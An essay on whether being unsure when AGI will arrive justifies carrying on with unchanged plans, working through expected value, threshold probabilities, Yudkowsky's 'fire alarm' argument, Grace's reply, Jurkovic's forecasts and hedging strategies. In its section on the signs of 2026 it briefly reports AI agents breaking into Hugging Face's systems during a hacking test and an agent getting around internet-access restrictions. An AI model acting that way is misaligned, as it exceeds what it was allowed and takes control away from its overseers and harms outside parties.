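# Whether agnosticism about AI timelines is compatible with unchanged decisions

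## What it means to be agnostic about AI timelines

An AI timeline is a person's set of beliefs about when very capable AI will arrive. This usually means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans do. Some heads of AI companies expect AGI within a few years, while surveys of AI researchers have pointed to the 2040s or later. Many people respond to this disagreement with agnosticism. They say that nobody knows the date, and they go on studying, saving and working as before. Going on as before can be consistent with not knowing, but it can also rest on a belief about the date that the person has not acknowledged. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the person means by not knowing, and what their choices are worth if AGI comes early and if it comes late.

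### AGI, transformative AI and timelines

Researchers have not settled on one definition of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines it as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills, and measures this with the kind of test battery that psychologists give to people. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

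The choice of definition can decide whether AGI lies in the future at all. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used five families of definition to test the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on psychological testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and there was no verdict under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the particular verdicts may be out of date, but people still disagree about what counts as AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president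 Greg Brockman said that he thought "we're there". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who writes about the practical use of AI, defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual work that people do on a computer, and judged a new Anthropic model "almost" there.

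Someone who says "I don't know when AGI will come" may therefore be unsure what the term means while holding quite firm views about the machines themselves. Fixing a definition removes that doubt, but forecasts can still be inconsistent. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' combined answers gave an even chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and an even chance of "full automation of labor" by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), attributes the 69-year gap partly to the fact that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The answers seem less consistent than that explanation implies. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI,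 quotes an earlier survey by the same lead researcher. Its question about occupations was whether machines "could be built" to do the work, which concerns feasibility. The two questions were therefore nearly the same, yet the answers were 44 and 121 years ahead. According to a comment under the essay, the order of the questions is a likely cause, because the people who gave the later date had first dated the automation of several single occupations and may have felt bound to put each harder one later.

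Transformative AI is defined by its effects, unlike AGI, which is defined by its abilities. The foundation Open Philanthropy introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers repeatedly took this to mean something smaller, which Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* blames on talk of a "4th industrial revolution", a phrase that usually denotes a far more modest change. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a somewhat looser threshold in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Examples that would meet it include AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. He chose this threshold because plans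 that come to fruition after it are likely to be severely disrupted, so it serves as a deadline for most of what people are trying to do.

AGI could exist for some time before it transforms anything. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the delay for AGI may be shorter. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Which date matters depends on the decision. A worker deciding whether to retrain needs to know when AI will affect jobs, while someone guarding against dangerous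 capabilities needs to know when those capabilities will first exist.

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. A full timeline is a set of credences that add up to one, with one for each range of dates and one for the possibility that AGI never arrives. "My timeline is 2040" is shorthand, usually for the median, the date by which the speaker thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The shorthand leaves out how the credences are spread across dates, which is what an agnostic most needs to state. Two people can share a median of 2040 while one gives arrival before 2030 a probability of 2 per cent and the other gives it 20 per cent, and they may have good reason to make different decisions.

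### Three things people mean by "I don't know when"

Sometimes "agnostic about AI timelines" describes someone whose credence is spread over a wide range of dates. Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that "we don't know", but in the same conversation he gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI and declined to rule out its arrival within nine months. A person in this position still has a timeline, though a broad one, and can say how likely they think transformative AI is in the next five years.

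Other people decline to give a probability at all. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* gives one reason, which is that a single number mixes questions the forecaster has thought through with questions on which they have no worked-out view, such as how many people will be doing original AGI research in fifteen years. Despite this objection, the piece gives a 3 to 10 per cent chance of AGI in the next ten to fifteen years and a 40 to 45 per cent chance in the 45 or so years after that. A stricter agnostic gives no figures and defends the refusal as a philosophical position in its own right.

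Calling oneself agnostic about AI timelines can also be a polite way of saying "not soon". A department head who is asked about AGI might reply that nobody can possibly know, in a tone that suggests the question won't matter until after she has left the job. She is considering only long timelines. She would readily grant that AGI might take fifty or a hundred years, but would be startled to hear a colleague say that it might take two.

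The belief that there is practically no chance of AGI in the next five years is a confident one. If a person thought only that AGI would come at some point in the next fifty years, and spread their credence evenly over that period, they would give it a 10 per cent chance of coming in the first five. Over two centuries, the chance would still be 2.5 per cent. To lower that to practically zero, a person needs information about the near future in particular. An even spread is only one way of representing ignorance, and someone may have grounds for putting less weight on the early years, but the fact that nobody knows when AGI will come is not a reason to do so.

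In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows AGI is decades away. He argues that they would have to know which pieces of the puzzle are missing and how hard each is to find, and people seldom understand a puzzle that well before they have solved it. He thinks the best forecasters would have said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" about earlier inventions, rather than a confident "decades", both long before and just before those inventions appeared. He also recalls a conference panel where most of the well-known researchers on stage agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One answer was a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense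 settles what a pronoun refers to. Scores then stood at 50 to 60 per cent, and within months a paper reported about 70.

Yudkowsky grants that the prediction had not failed, and one anecdote told by the questioner cannot establish how a whole profession thinks. His argument about missing pieces is stronger, but it implies that someone who cannot tell what is missing should not be sure that AGI is near, any more than that it is far off. The argument removes a reason for treating the chance of early arrival as zero, but it does not estimate that chance.

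### Three things people mean by "unchanged"

"I carry on as before" is no clearer than "I don't know when". For example, a researcher about to begin a book on housing policy would write it if she had never considered that AGI might come soon. If she still writes it after considering this, her decision is unchanged in the ordinary sense.

Someone who has never thought about AGI and someone who is sure it is forty years off will act alike in most of their plans, which is why people confuse the two. But the second person might conclude that there is ample time for a slow, careful book on how governments should handle AGI, which the first would not think to write. Doing what a confident sceptic would do is therefore a different standard from doing what one did before thinking about AGI.

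A decision can also be unchanged in the sense that the same act is best whenever AGI arrives. Mending a leaking roof before winter is worth the money whether AGI comes in two years or fifty. This sense does not depend on what a person had planned before. Suppose the researcher drops her book in favour of short articles as a hedge, because they will do tolerably well whether AGI comes early or late. She has changed her earlier decision, but she will not need to revise the new one as forecasts move.

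Agnosticism about AI timelines goes wrong when people say they are uncertain but act as if they were certain. In his Forethought essay, Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year. The experts also find it credible that it will not erupt, so the mayor says he is uncertain but carries on as if it won't. The example is persuasive because planning an evacuation is a small burden compared with losing the town. If the only possible precaution were to abandon the town for good, a 20 per cent chance might or might not be enough to justify it, because the decision depends on what is at stake on each side as well as on the probability.

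### When the earlier act remains best

Decision theorists combine the two with the expected value rule:

EV(a) = sum over dates t of p(t) × u(a,t)

Here a is an act, p(t) is the credence that AGI arrives at date t (with "never" as one of the dates), and u(a,t) is how good the outcome is if the person does a and AGI arrives at t. For each act, the person multiplies the value of the outcome at each date by the probability of that date and adds up the results, then chooses the act with the highest total. This form of the rule assumes that the act does not affect when AGI arrives, which is a safe assumption for a household but a doubtful one for a government. Sarma and colleagues make a related complaint that a forecast giving some event a 20 per cent chance does little to help an official judge whether a given policy would change that chance.

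A person can often decide without doing the full calculation. Suppose getting soaked is 10 times as bad as carrying an umbrella all day. If the nuisance of carrying it counts as 1, taking the umbrella gains 9 on a wet day and loses 1 on a dry day. If p is the chance of rain, taking it is better when 9p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 10 per cent. This is the threshold probability, the point at which a different act becomes best. In general, if switching to another act gains G when the feared event happens and loses C when it does not, the threshold is C/(C + G). A person who has no idea whether the chance of rain is 30 or 70 per cent still knows to take the umbrella, because both figures are above the threshold.

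The same calculation applies when AGI could arrive before a slow project has its effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, and estimates that a book needs about five years to have its effect. If a book that comes too late is worth nothing, the project keeps 80 per cent of its value. Suppose that the author's next best option is a series of articles worth half as much as a successful book, at any date. She should then write the book unless the chance of transformative AI within five years is above 50 per cent. One in five is well below that, so her wide uncertainty about timelines leaves the decision to write the book unchanged.

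But suppose the articles would have three times the value of the book if AGI comes early, because so few people are yet working on the problem, and half its value otherwise. The threshold drops to one in seven, about 14 per cent, so with the same credence of one in five, she should now write the articles. The figures are made up, but Ord allows for the effect, since he expects work on AI safety to be more neglected now than it will be later. The amount of good that a given effort does if AGI arrives at a given date is usually called leverage. People who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about what to do because they judge the payoffs differently. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines*, for example, accepts Ord's wide spread but still thinks that most people should concentrate on early arrival.

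People often invoke a threshold without showing where it comes from. In a comment on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, one reader says a 10 per cent chance of current methods leading to AGI is "more than enough" to justify the effective altruism movement's work on AI. That may be true, but nobody can check whether the threshold should be 10 per cent, 1 per cent or 30 per cent without a statement of what the work would achieve and what else the same people could do.

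If a₀ is the earlier act, the question about agnosticism is which credence distributions p and payoffs u make EV(a₀) at least as high as EV(b) for every other act b available to the person.

If a₀ is at least as good as every alternative at every date, it is also at least as good on average, whatever probabilities we give the dates. The roof before winter is such a case, and here even someone who refuses to give any probability can justifiably carry on. If some alternative does better at even one date, a person certain of that date should switch, so the agnostic has to say something about p to justify staying with a₀. With a threshold of 50 per cent, "somewhere between 5 and 40" is enough. With a threshold of 14 per cent, the same answer leaves the decision open, and a person who carries on regardless is acting as though p were below 14 per cent.

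## The alien message and waiting for a clear sign

A person who cannot say whether the chance of AGI arriving early is above or below their threshold may offer another defence for keeping their plans: AGI is probably decades away, and there will be signs when it gets close, so they can wait until then to change anything. A short thought experiment about aliens has become a standard reply to this argument.

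In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article in *The Independent*. They imagined a superior alien civilisation sending a message that it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that we would probably not reply "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", but that this was more or less how people were responding to AI. Little serious research on the risks was going on outside a handful of non-profit institutes.

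Yudkowsky uses the idea in his 2017 essay on fire alarms and credits it to Russell. In his version, the aliens are thirty years away and their ship is already visible through telescopes, so nobody can doubt that they are coming. Russell retold the story in *Human Compatible* (2019). In Time magazine's account, the aliens email a warning that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. After more than 30,000 people signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, Russell told the magazine that "humanity returned to the office".

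The story tests whether a date decades away is enough, by itself, to excuse doing nothing today. It isn't, because the date matters only in relation to how long the preparations take. If the aliens land in T years and getting ready takes L years, the work has to begin within T − L years. With thirty years' notice and ten years of preparation, humanity can spend two decades on other things. If the preparation takes forty years, humanity is already late. (With three years' notice, the harder question is what anyone can still finish.)

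Russell makes the same point in the book with an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. The economist Robin Hanson notes in a critical review, *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020), that Russell himself expected superintelligent AI in about eighty years. Russell still wanted work to start at once, because he thought the whole field would have to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives, and a change that large takes a long time.

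### Yudkowsky's argument against waiting

If people have really worked out that it is too early for useful work on making AGI safe, Yudkowsky says, they should be able to produce a schedule showing what needs doing and how long before AGI arrives each part should start. He thinks someone with no schedule is probably putting the work off. He would also expect people who had worked it out to have spent a couple of hours looking for something useful to do, and to be alarmed at finding nothing.

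Many people have no schedule because they assume they will see AGI coming. Yudkowsky responds with the examples of two inventors who failed to see their own inventions coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. The physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

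Two hand-picked cases cannot show how often this happens, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said "decades" when flight really was decades away. He concludes from the examples that not seeing how to build something feels much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. If he is right, a researcher's sense that AGI is far off is poor evidence that it is.

Yudkowsky adds two reasons why AI researchers might be surprised. The first project to succeed will be the one with the best ideas, so an average researcher's knowledge is a weak guide to when that will happen. Most physicists would still have thought nuclear energy was far off while Fermi's reactor was running in a squash court in Chicago. Researchers also judge the difficulty of the remaining work by the tools they have now. When Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how long it took before one graduate student could do in a week what the whole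 field could once do with neural networks, the most common answer was five years.

Progress in AI is also hard to judge while it is happening. People once thought that a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which mainly showed that a machine could play superb chess without it. A sceptic can respond to any later success in the same way, by saying that the task turned out to be easier than it looked.

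### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky thinks that people hesitate over such signs partly for fear of looking foolish, and he supports this with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke began to enter the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent did something about it, compared with 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. On Yudkowsky's reading, each student looked around to see whether the others were worried, and saw people who were trying to look calm. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicts that there will be signs of AGI but no equivalent of a fire alarm, and that people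 will go on arguing about what the signs mean.

The smoke study has little replication behind it. Katja Grace (2021), the lead researcher on several large surveys of AI experts, describes a filmed rerun in *Beyond fire alarms*, her reply to Yudkowsky. The professor in the film told her that the participants were real and that people were always slower when they had company, but his team never wrote up the rerun.

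The wider finding, that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, has far more support. *Bystander Effect* (Barleben and O'Mahony) describes a 1981 review in which people on their own helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75 per cent of people on their own helped, compared with less than 53 per cent of those in groups. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations on average, a fairly modest effect.

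The effect was smaller when the danger was obvious. The British Psychological Society reported an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which participants could help a woman when a man became violent. If the man was small and skinny, 50 per cent of participants went to help when alone and 6 per cent when someone was with them. If he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent. This suggests that the presence of other people would matter much less once a threat from AI became obvious, though Yudkowsky doubts that the threat will become obvious in time.

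It is less clear that embarrassment explains what happened in the smoke. Most of the students who stayed said they took the smoke for something harmless, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas". In another of Latané and Darley's experiments, participants sat in separate rooms and heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. They were slower to get help if they believed others were listening, although nobody could see how they reacted. The usual explanation is that each person felt less responsible. People may likewise do nothing about AI because they assume somebody better qualified is dealing with it, which is a different problem from being afraid to look silly.

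Yudkowsky also proposes a test for anyone who feels that a 50 per cent chance of AGI within some number of years is too uncertain to act on. The test is to imagine that everyone on Earth gave the same estimate and agreed that a particular policy was the right response. If following the policy then feels much easier, the person's hesitation did not come from uncertainty about the date, because the estimate has not changed.

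The test is useful, but general agreement would change more than how foolish a person feels. A government that would join a worldwide halt to AI development may have good reasons not to halt alone. In the expected value rule, the imagined agreement changes u(a,t), the worth of the act, but not p(t). A fairer test would be to consider what the person would do if everyone else behaved as they do now and nobody ever found out.

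### Why the wait may never seem to get shorter

Someone who does not care about looking foolish might still expect to get a warning, because the estimated time to AGI should shrink as AGI approaches. That depends on how AGI arrives. Suppose a person rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, and let E be the number of rolls they should expect to make. They always make the first roll, and 19 times out of 20 it fails and puts them back where they started, so

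E = 1 + (19/20) × E

which gives E = 20. The calculation is the same after any number of failures. Just before the roll that shows a 1, the correct estimate is still twenty more rolls.

If each roll is a year, this person says "about twenty years" every year until AGI arrives. A plan to start preparing when the estimate falls to five years would never take effect. Yet the chance of arrival within the next five years was 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, all along. This exceeds the 14 per cent threshold for the researcher choosing between a book and a series of articles, so she should have switched at the start.

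When the chance per year is unknown, the expected wait can grow as uneventful years pass. Suppose a die is equally likely to have 20 sides or 100. The expected wait for a 1 is then 60 rolls. After twenty rolls without a 1, the die is more likely to have 100 sides, and the expected wait has grown to about 76 more rolls. Uneventful years can likewise lead a forecaster to expect AGI later, even when it is about to arrive.

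But AGI may depend on a series of breakthroughs rather than a single chance event. Suppose it needs four, each with a one-in-five chance per year once the previous one is in place. The expected wait is again twenty years at the outset, but it falls to fifteen, ten and then five as the breakthroughs come. Anyone who could count them would get a real warning, although AGI might still come within a year of the third. Yudkowsky replies, as he does about the missing pieces of the puzzle, that we cannot count them.

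Surveys of AI researchers suggest that he overstates this. In the survey Yudkowsky quotes, researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task within 44 years. In the 2023 survey, it was within 24 years. The expected wait shrank by about twenty years in well under a decade, whereas the expected wait for a particular number on a die stays the same however many times it has been rolled. The researchers may be wrong about the date, but they seem to think they have learned something about it.

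### What waiting can teach

In Yudkowsky's story the aliens are visible and on their way, but people disagree about whether AGI is comparable, since nobody knows when it will come or what form it will take. Hanson's review objects that we are hearing only that something will affect us in some way at some point, and that we will know much more about it a decade beforehand. This is like a warning about nuclear weapons in 1500, when there was little anyone could usefully have done. Advanced AI might consist of many limited services, none able to act on a global scale, and work aimed at a single powerful machine would then be wasted. Engineers have nearly always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to stop it failing, so Hanson would gather general resources and wait.

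Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree most directly about that final decade. If Hanson is right that we will know a lot more ten years beforehand, waiting is much safer than Yudkowsky believes. Hanson's point about design was stronger in 2020 than it is now, since researchers today have capable systems whose failures they can study, but it still applies to machines that work quite differently from these.

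In economics, option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Suppose a team can afford only one attempt at a safeguard, which costs 4. Two kinds of AGI are equally likely, and the safeguard is worth 20 if it suits the kind that arrives and nothing if it doesn't. If the team starts now, it has to guess, and the attempt is worth 0.5 × 20 − 4 = 6. If it waits a year and learns which kind is coming, the attempt is worth 20 − 4 = 16, provided AGI hasn't already arrived. If there is a 5 per cent chance that it has, waiting is worth 0.95 × 16 = 15.2, far more than starting now. But if the team learns nothing during the year, waiting is worth only 0.95 × 6 = 5.7, slightly less than starting now.

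These made-up figures show that waiting can be worthwhile even if we learn nothing about when AGI will come, as long as we learn what to build. They also overstate the benefit of waiting, because in the example the team gets the safeguard as soon as it pays for it. Real research takes years, and people often find out what works through early attempts, so anyone who waits for a clearer picture is relying on others to start sooner.

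Postponement can also become a habit. In the early days of the research institute he co-founded, Yudkowsky noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" were quite often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. He started telling students who meant to give later to donate about $5 every three months, changing the amount and the organisation each time so that they kept reconsidering. He also advised people who meant to work on AI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they could, and to publish it. Such small steps take little money or time and keep the larger choice open. Ord also warns against putting off action until the uncertainty clears.

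### Choosing the sign in advance

Grace doubts that people need an alarm. Groups often ignore real ones, she points out, and in the filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people in groups stayed in their seats while an alarm rang. Concern about a danger usually builds gradually, as a few people speak up and make it easier for others to do so. Scientists' worries about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA spread this way, without any single moment that convinced everybody. She therefore rejects the argument that, because no alarm will sound, people should act now as though the worst were true. She thinks they should instead read the evidence as it comes in and correct for the influence of other people's calm. She does suspect that collective action on AI will come too late.

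She also observes that fire alarms exist because somebody built them. Somebody decided how much smoke should set off the alarm and what people should do when it rang, and they did so before there was a fire, when nobody was embarrassed to be cautious. An individual can also decide in advance what development would make them change course, and will then at least notice if they are tempted to change that criterion.

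I find it hard to see what Yudkowsky could object to in such a plan, provided its triggers come early enough.

It supplies the schedule he asks for and doesn't require anyone else's agreement. A trigger such as "when experts agree that AGI is five years away" doesn't meet the proviso, because the experts may never agree, and if AGI arrives like a roll of the die, their estimate may never fall to five years. A measurable AI ability is a better trigger. The researcher with the housing book might decide to drop the book once an AI system can write, unaided, a policy report that her department would publish. She would still need enough time after that to do something more useful.

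In AI policy, a promise of this form is called an if-then commitment. A developer commits to taking a certain precaution if its model shows a certain dangerous ability. Several AI companies have made such commitments, and they have kept the less demanding ones better than the more demanding ones. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took a similar precaution over hacking in February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*.

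That same month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its framework. It began releasing the model two days later and, as Axios described in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In these cases, crossing a threshold led to tighter controls but did not stop a release. An individual doesn't face competitors, but also has nobody to hold them to the plan.

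### The signs of 2026

Yudkowsky predicted that no sign short of a working AGI would be clear enough for everyone to accept it and feel free to act. The events of 2026 were a hard test of this prediction. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI then suspended part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

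In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

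All this fits Grace's picture of gradually building concern better than the picture of people sitting silently in a smoke-filled room. In 2017 Yudkowsky expected that even "maybe ten years" would become respectable to say only very shortly before AGI arrived. The heads of AI companies now talk openly about AGI arriving in a few years. Either the fear of looking foolish was weaker than he thought or AGI is very near, and we can't tell which from their willingness to speak.

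But he was right that people would not agree on what the signs meant. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). The accord that he and six technology companies signed in late September was voluntary. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, but neither committed to slowing down.

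The incidents also concerned control of existing systems, so a person can take them very seriously without changing their view of when AGI will arrive. Someone waiting for a sign that everybody accepted would still have been waiting in October 2026, after two of the leading AI companies had suspended some of their own training.

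## Being told that AGI is three years away

A date is a more definite sign than any incident, and some people have planned around one. In December 2024 Nikola Jurkovic, who had run workshops on preparing for early AGI, published a guide for people who shared his median estimate of three years until AGI. By AGI he meant a system able to do 95 per cent of the remote work that existed in 2022. He took his date, the end of 2027, as given and asked what a person should do about it.

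Much of Jurkovic's advice concerns speed. Someone who plans to spend a year at an unimportant machine-learning firm to earn credentials for an AGI company should consider applying to the AGI company now. He argues that the only work that matters is work people must finish before AGI arrives, because AGI can do the rest. Researchers outside the companies should multiply a topic's importance by the probability that a company will use their results. A rough test of that probability is whether the company's employees would share the paper on their office chat. Jurkovic also advises writing down what one plans to have done by the end of each year, staying out of debt in case a job requires security clearance, and arranging one's investments to suit the short timeline. He tells people to look after their health, since three years is too long to work at an unsustainable pace.

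He calls these actions "robustly good", but some of them are good only if AGI comes early. Exercise is worthwhile whenever AGI arrives, but an applicant who skips the year spent earning credentials and gets turned down is worse off if AGI is twenty years away. One reader of the guide warned that people would need both high confidence and very good timing to plan around what AGI will soon do for them. Another doubted that only the work done before AGI matters, since AI might improve gradually and raise productivity at an ordinary rate.

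A median forecast of three years also means a 50% chance that AGI takes longer. Anyone who plans only for AGI by the end of 2027 because that is their median ignores the half of their credence that falls later.

### How the date moved

Jurkovic's median has since moved away from 2027 and returned to it. He had expected the best score on SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems repair real software, to reach about 85 per cent by the end of June 2025. A reader who checked the official leaderboard around that time found 65 per cent, or 80 if the model could make many attempts and a second model picked the best. Jurkovic also erred in the other direction, giving a 37 per cent chance that OpenAI would rate one of its models a "High" biological and chemical risk during 2025. The company did so in July.

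In February 2026 he moved his median forecast to the end of 2029. He wrote that his forecasts for 2025 had been a bit too bullish, and that the progress AI did make had affected the world less than he expected. He no longer endorsed the dates in the guide, but he thought its recommendations were still sound.

On 17 November 2026 he moved his AGI forecast back to the end of 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down. His main reason was a report on Anthropic published twelve days earlier by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. He described this as going back to roughly the three-year timeline, but the end of 2027 was by then only about thirteen months away, which changes what a person can usefully do. In another recent post, Jurkovic puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 and says that most non-technical people in AI safety are pursuing plans unlikely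 to pay off within six to twelve months.

### What the sure-thing principle allows

People who take early dates seriously often ask professed agnostics whether they would change their plans if a completely reliable source told them that AGI was three years away. Anyone who would, they argue, should change them now. Most people admit that they would change something, so their current plans seem to reveal a hidden belief that AGI is far off.

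The closest thing to a justification for this step is the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He describes a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election affects whether it is a good purchase. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was. He should therefore buy without waiting for the result.

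The expected value rule shows why this works. Take two acts, a and b, and an event E with probability p. The difference between the two acts is

EV(a) − EV(b) = p × [u(a, E) − u(b, E)] + (1 − p) × [u(a, not E) − u(b, not E)]

When both brackets are positive, a is better whatever p is, as with the leaking roof. When they have opposite signs, whether a is better depends on p and on the size of each bracket.

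The challenge establishes only what a person would do on hearing "three years", not what they would do on hearing "forty". If they would change their plans in the first case and keep them in the second, Savage's principle does not settle what they should do, and they have to make some judgment about p.

Like the expected value rule, the principle requires that the act not affect the event. A student might reason that revision is wasted if she passes anyway and wasted if she fails, but she would be overlooking that revising makes her more likely to pass.

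### Carrying on, sprinting and hedging

In this example, which uses new made-up figures, the researcher with the housing book has three options. She can carry on with the book. She can sprint, which means giving up her work on housing, living on her savings and working on AI policy as hard as she can for three years. Or she can hedge by keeping her post and writing short articles, some of them about AI. "Early" means that AGI arrives within three years.

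| Act | AGI comes early | AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 10 |
| Sprint | 10 | 2 |
| Hedge | 8 | 8 |

If p is the chance of early arrival, carrying on is worth 10 × (1 − p) on average. Sprinting is worth 10p + 2 × (1 − p), or 2 + 8p. The hedge is worth 8 whatever happens. Carrying on therefore beats the hedge when p is below 20 per cent, and sprinting beats it when p is above 75 per cent. She should hedge when p is between those two figures.

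Suppose she says she would sprint if a reliable source told her that AGI was three years away. She is right, because sprinting would then be worth 10 and carrying on would be worth nothing. But if her current credence in early arrival is 10 per cent, carrying on is worth 9, the hedge 8 and the sprint only 2.8. So she can consistently carry on with her book while admitting that the news would change her plans.

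At 50 per cent, carrying on is worth only 5, while the sprint is worth 6 and the hedge is worth 8. So the challenge would be right that she ought to change her plans, but she ought to choose the hedge rather than the proposed sprint.

Someone who held Jurkovic's original view, with a median of three years, would be in this position. On these payoffs, they should follow the parts of his guide that are also useful if AGI is late and be wary of the parts that resemble a sprint. His remark that the recommendations still held after his median changed by two years also makes sense, because the hedge is the best choice over a wide range of credences, and a two-year change will often stay within that range.

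This result depends heavily on the payoffs. If the hedge were worth only 5 in both cases, it would never be best, and she should switch straight from carrying on to sprinting at about 44 per cent. Many compromises are that poor. A researcher who gives half her time to AI policy may never learn enough about it to be useful, and may also write a worse book.

Forecasters who are far more worried than most also recommend something like a hedge. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi says that superintelligence could arrive in 2027 and that a plan isn't good if it presumes more time than that. He says the same of a plan that presumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. By these standards, neither the researcher's book nor the sprint is a good plan, because the book presumes more time and the sprint has no fallback.

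### Ten miners and two shafts

The hedge can be the best choice even though it is not the best in either column of the table. She would have done better to sprint if AGI comes early, or to carry on if it comes late.

A well-known philosophical case, which Derek Parfit took from Donald Regan, has this structure. Ten miners are underground, all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten miners live, and if they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and only the lowest miner drowns. The rescuers think the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft.

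Blocking shaft A saves five miners on average, and so does blocking shaft B. Blocking neither shaft is certain to save nine, so the rescuers should do that, even though they know that blocking the shaft the miners are in would save more. They should block a shaft only if they become more than 90 per cent sure that the miners are in it.

In *Ifs and Oughts* (2010), Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane examine an argument that seems to prove the opposite. The miners are in A or in B. If they are in A, we ought to block A. If they are in B, we ought to block B. So we ought to block one or the other. Each premise sounds right, but the conclusion is plainly wrong. Kolodny and MacFarlane accept the premises and reject the reasoning. On their view, even if the miners are in A and "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A" is true, it doesn't follow that we ought to block A. Other philosophers say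 that "ought" has two senses, one relative to the facts and another relative to what the rescuers know.

On either view, the researcher can be right to hedge even when AGI is three years away and "if AGI is three years away, I ought to sprint" is true for her, because she doesn't know that AGI is that close.

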